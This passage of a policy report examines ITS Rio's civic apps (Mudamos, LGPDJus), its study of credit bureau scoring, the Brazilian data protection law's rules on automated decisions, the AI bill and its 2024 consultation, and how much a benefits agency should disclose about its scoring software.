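Mudamos, a debating website in 2015, became an app in April 2017 with money from a Google award. Citizens use it to propose bills and sign other people's. A federal bill needs about 1.5 million signatures, a state bill can need 60,000 and a municipal one usually needs only 300, according to ITS Rio's *Mudamos*, so the institute had high hopes for municipal lawmaking. LATINNO's *Mudamos App* records more than 100,000 downloads and a partnership with the municipality of João Pessoa, but the download count doesn't show how many people signed bills or whether any became law. In 2020, the institute was still making the legal case for electronic signatures in ITS Rio's *Parecer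 sobre assinaturas eletrônicas em projetos de lei de iniciativa popular*.

The app's code is public, and ITS Rio says that anyone can use it to verify signatures. The institute also registers the lists on a blockchain, a shared record designed to expose later changes, so that its own staff cannot add or remove names unnoticed. But the trade website CriptoFácil reported that the app registered identities and signatures through software from a private company, OriginalMy. Someone who read all of ITS Rio's code could therefore still have to trust OriginalMy on whether each signature came from a real voter.

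LGPDJus lets people ask the state court of Santa Catarina what personal data it holds about them and request corrections or deletion. The court and ITS Rio built it under a 2021 agreement, with help from the innovation laboratory of the Brazilian Magistrates Association. According to ITS Rio's *LGPDJus*, the British government also supported the project, which launched in October 2021. The court's account, *LGPDjus*, by Francoski, Moresco and colleagues including Steibel, gives the launch date as 30 July.

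Anyone can read about the data protection law in the app without registering. Users who want to know whether the court holds their data must give a name, taxpayer number and email address. To see or change the data, they must also send photos of an identity document and of themselves holding it. The court checks the photos partly with facial identification and then deletes them. It normally has 15 days to answer a request.

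The app is not connected to the court's databases, so staff have to look up the answers themselves. This separation limits the damage if someone breaks into the app and makes it easier for other public bodies to copy. The code is public, but it shows only how a request reaches an official. The blockchain record can prove that nobody altered the court's reply, but not that the reply was complete.

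Recorded use is low. Francoski and colleagues counted nearly 1,000 downloads and 261 registered users, but they don't give the date of the count. ITS Rio had consulted seven potential users on the design: two lawyers, a notary, a prison officer, two civil servants and the director of an IT company. Six of the seven worked in the law or for the state, so the group was a poor guide to what other citizens would need.

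### Build, share or buy

LGPDJus is a good candidate for sharing because it mostly carries messages. Another court could change the menus and links and run its own copy. A model that scores benefit claims is harder to share, since its scores depend on the past claims it was trained on. An agency with different claimants would have to test it again and perhaps retrain it.

Building a system gives an agency the most control, but only if it can keep the staff to maintain it. The INSS had not even replaced the staff it needed to analyse claims. Buying may be quicker, but the agency is then guaranteed access only to what the contract specifies.

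ITS Rio's advice on contracts mostly concerns data. Its guide for public bodies, *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD) e Setor Público* (2019), recommends that they review every contract that involves personal data. The table applies this to the hypothetical benefits agency. Where ITS Rio has no specific recommendation, the last column gives another basis for the term or marks it as an illustration.

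| Question | Possible contract term | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What may the supplier do with the data? | Use them only to provide this service | The LGPD's limits on transfers to private firms, as ITS Rio's guide explains them |
| Where are the data? | The supplier lists all storage abroad | The guide's warning that cloud storage can be an international transfer |
| Where did each fact come from? | Every item carries its source | ITS Rio's recommendation to credit bureaus |
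| Who owns the code? | The agency owns what it pays to develop and has a lasting licence for the rest | Illustration; the CGU's AI policy also protects ownership of its own systems |
| What may auditors see? | The model, training data, logs and test results, in confidence where necessary | Illustration |
| What happens at the end? | The supplier hands over the data, logs and model in a usable format and deletes its copies | The LGPD's requirement of structured, interoperable public data; the rest is illustration |

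The last term also affects the price. Suppose the current supplier charges R$2 million a year and a rival offers the same service for R$1.6 million. If the agency must spend R$3 million to rebuild its records and train a new model, it needs seven and a half years to recover that cost, so the current supplier has little reason to lower its price. If a handover clause cuts the cost of switching to R$400,000, the agency recovers it in one year.

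A contract does not relieve the agency of responsibility. Under the LGPD, the body that decides how to use personal data is the controller, and a body that processes the data on its behalf is an operator. For example, the state company Dataprev is an operator when it handles another agency's data. Operators share liability for damage if they break the law or ignore the controller's lawful instructions. An agency should therefore put its instructions in writing, or it may struggle to prove that the supplier ignored them.

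### The credit bureau study

ITS Rio's closest look at software that ranks people is a 2017 study of private firms. The researchers examined Serasa Experian's Mosaic, which sorts people into socio-economic groups, and Boa Vista's Data Plus, which supplies data on identified individuals. They read contracts and product descriptions and compared the companies' practices with Brazilian law. They did not test the algorithms or measure the results for different groups, so their findings on discrimination concern only risks.

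The researchers objected to Mosaic's use of group names and pictures that could encourage exclusion. They pointed out that records of stolen documents might count against people who live in unsafe areas. They also thought the lifestyle and social class data in Data Plus could be excessive for judging credit.

It also included the social identification number that the state gives to people in welfare programmes. The register of these numbers is not public, and the researchers could not tell how the company had obtained them. People may have given the company their numbers themselves. But the case matters to benefits agencies because data that people supply to get help from the state could end up in a commercial profile.

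The researchers were most worried about secrecy. Serasa Experian described its sources only in general terms, and its client contracts excluded any duty to name those sources. Neither company had a proper channel for people to ask how it used their data. In 2014 the Superior Court of Justice had ruled that credit scoring was lawful and generally did not require consent, but that companies had to tell people on request which sources and personal information they had used.

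ITS Rio accepted some trade secrecy but argued that it cannot justify hiding a whole system. It said companies should publish their procedures and algorithms in a form that lets people understand the main parameters, the possible results and how the system affects them. It also doubted that full disclosure would help most people much, since even the designers of a machine learning system may be unable to predict its output.

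The study's 11 recommendations need some adjustment for a benefits agency, because no other agency can grant the benefit, while a borrower may find another lender. Borrowers' choice is limited too, as they could hardly avoid both of the credit bureaus studied, which were the two largest in Brazil.

The recommendation to identify the source of every piece of data applies well here too. In the earlier example, a source label would have shown the woman that the error was in her employer's record. The agency should also use as little data as possible and tell people about unexpected uses without waiting to be asked.

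ITS Rio wanted each bureau to set up something like an ombudsman's office, where people could see and correct their data. At a benefits agency, that office would also need the power to reopen a decision and pay what the agency owes, because a claimant may have no income while she waits.

Other recommendations don't work as written for a benefits agency. Bureaus were supposed to supply anonymous information where possible, but a benefits agency has to know whom it is paying. Bureaus were also never supposed to use sensitive data, which include health data, but nobody can assess a sickness claim without medical records. The agency needs a narrower rule that lets it use health data to assess the claim, but not to draw conclusions about unrelated parts of the claimant's life.

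### The right to review

Article 20 of the LGPD lets people request a review of fully automated decisions. It also requires the organisation to give them clear information about its criteria and procedures if they ask, though it may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the claimant has to rely on the data protection authority, which may audit the system for discrimination but is not required to.

The 2018 text guaranteed human review. A provisional measure removed it in December of that year. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Bolsonaro vetoed the provision. The article therefore does not prevent an agency from having one program review the output of another.

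ITS Rio wrote its guide for public bodies while Congress was still debating the measure. The guide mentions the measure but not Article 20. Its list of individual rights comes from Article 18 and includes access, correction and deletion. The omission of Article 20 is serious because the guide was meant for bodies already automating their work.

The guide is more useful on what officials must publish without being asked. Under Article 23, a public body must tell people when it processes personal data, on what legal basis, for what purpose and by what procedures, preferably on its website. "Procedures" is arguably broad enough to include a scoring model, though an agency could try to comply with one vague page. The rules also depend on the institution's activity. The state-owned bank Caixa Econômica Federal follows the private-sector rules when it offers a loan, but the public-sector rules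 when it handles unemployment insurance.

The data protection authority's sanctions are awkward to use against the state. It cannot fine public bodies, but it can issue a warning, publicise the breach, or block or delete the data. Blocking data would put pressure on a benefits agency, but it could also stop payments to the people the law is supposed to protect. The authority's guide for public bodies, ANPD (2023), covers the legal grounds for using data and the rules on sharing and publishing it.

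### The AI bill

The original text of Bill 2338/2023 would go further. Public bodies would have to consult the public before using a high-risk system, and log who used it, in which case and for what purpose. People would have a right to an explanation and to review by a competent official. Public bodies would also have to publish preliminary risk assessments, and stop using a system if they could not eliminate or substantially reduce its risks.

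These duties would help the woman in the example more than Article 20 does, especially if they also covered decisions that an official had merely approved. But the Senate changed the bill before passing it in December 2024 and sending it to the Chamber of Deputies, so the original text can't be relied on to show the final duties. There is no sign that the bill had become law by December 2026.

ITS Rio has paid more attention to the bill's overall burden. *O que queremos da Inteligência Artificial?*, the report on its 2024 consultation, counts 56 duties in the bill, against 39 in the European Union's AI Act, and concludes that about 35% of more than 100 Brazilian AI applications could be high-risk. The count of duties is a crude measure, because keeping a log and redesigning a model each count as one. It also does not show how many duties would fall on the state.

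The institute also criticised Congress for moving quickly on the bill with what it considered too little participation. The Marco Civil da Internet, by contrast, had taken seven years of open discussion. The institute had to file an access to information request to get all the contributions the Senate had received.

### What the 2024 consultation can tell us

ITS Rio ran the six-month consultation with Abranet, an association of internet companies. More than 1,300 people registered on the website, where they could post proposals and comments under seven headings. The organisers also held workshops and sector meetings. Talks and hackathons at the technology festival Campus Party in São Paulo, Recife and Goiânia drew more than 3,000 people.

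Risk control attracted 23% of the online contributions, competitiveness 17% and employment 14%. ITS Rio does not give the total number of contributions, so we can't work out how many comments each topic received. It also does not say how many of the people who registered wrote anything, and anyone who posted more than once could have been counted each time.

One participant quoted in the report wanted the public to know whenever AI is in use, which data it uses and who developed it. Another proposed a voluntary ethics seal for companies, with transparency as one of the criteria. Contributions on public services covered how AI could improve or hinder access to them, though copyright was also prominent under that heading. The recommendations include audits, open data and better digital infrastructure for public services. The report gives no figure for how many participants wanted the government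 to disclose its own systems.

The participants chose to take part, and many of the events were for people who already worked in technology or had a strong interest in it. Their answers are a useful list of concerns, but they cannot show what Brazilians in general think. ITS Rio is fairly careful when it reports more questions and neutral comments than clear support or opposition. But neutral comments give little support to its conclusion that the engaged public wants the government to exploit AI without creating barriers to its development.

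The report also prioritises data centres, energy and chips, while saying that public debate neglects infrastructure. Some participants did ask for more computing power, but the priority seems to come at least as much from the organisers as from the contributions.

### How much to disclose

The case for wide disclosure is strongest where people cannot refuse to deal with the state. An agency that wrongly rejects claims may save money in the short term, so it has a weak incentive to look for its mistakes. Claimants, journalists and researchers have better reasons to look, but they need to know what the software does. If only the agency and its supplier know, the public has to trust them, even though they have the most to lose from a scandal.

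The most serious objection to disclosure is that it could help people commit fraud. Suppose the software sends 1,000 claims a month for extra checks, and 150 of them are fraudulent. If the agency publishes the exact threshold and weights, 50 of the fraudsters might adjust their claims and avoid detection. At R$1,500 per claim, that would cost R$75,000 a month. But if the same information enabled 60 honest people to overturn wrongful refusals, they would gain R$90,000. With slightly different numbers, the loss would exceed the gain, so an agency that relies on this objection should have to produce an estimate.

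It can often avoid the choice by disclosing the criteria while keeping the threshold secret. A criterion is also much safer to publish if people can't easily fake the facts it depends on. A claimant who learns that missing contributions lower her chances can send in payslips, which the agency can check, but a fraudster who learns that the software looks for identical phrases in medical letters can reword them.

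Security can justify more secrecy. The access to information law lets public bodies classify information whose release would endanger, for example, an ongoing inspection or investigation. The LGPD mostly does not apply to data processing done solely for public security or national defence, although it still requires proportionality and due process there. These rules can justify withholding particular details, but not hiding the existence of a system that scores ordinary benefit claims.

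Good suppliers may stay away or charge more if a contract forces them to reveal their methods to competitors. A confidential audit avoids much of this problem, but claimants must then trust the auditor, and they still need reasons for their own refusals. The agency can also state its disclosure terms before companies bid, so that suppliers who find them unacceptable can decline to take part, a choice claimants don't have.

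ITS Rio leans towards wide disclosure on private credit scoring, where it wanted companies to publish the main workings of their systems despite trade secrecy. Its position on the state's own systems is less definite. In its credit bureau study, ITS Rio cites the legal grounds for official secrecy only in connection with personal data, and does not discuss how far they should protect an algorithm. In its guide for public bodies, it asks officials to balance transparency with privacy, and cites a European opinion that the right of access exists mainly to keep public authorities under democratic control.
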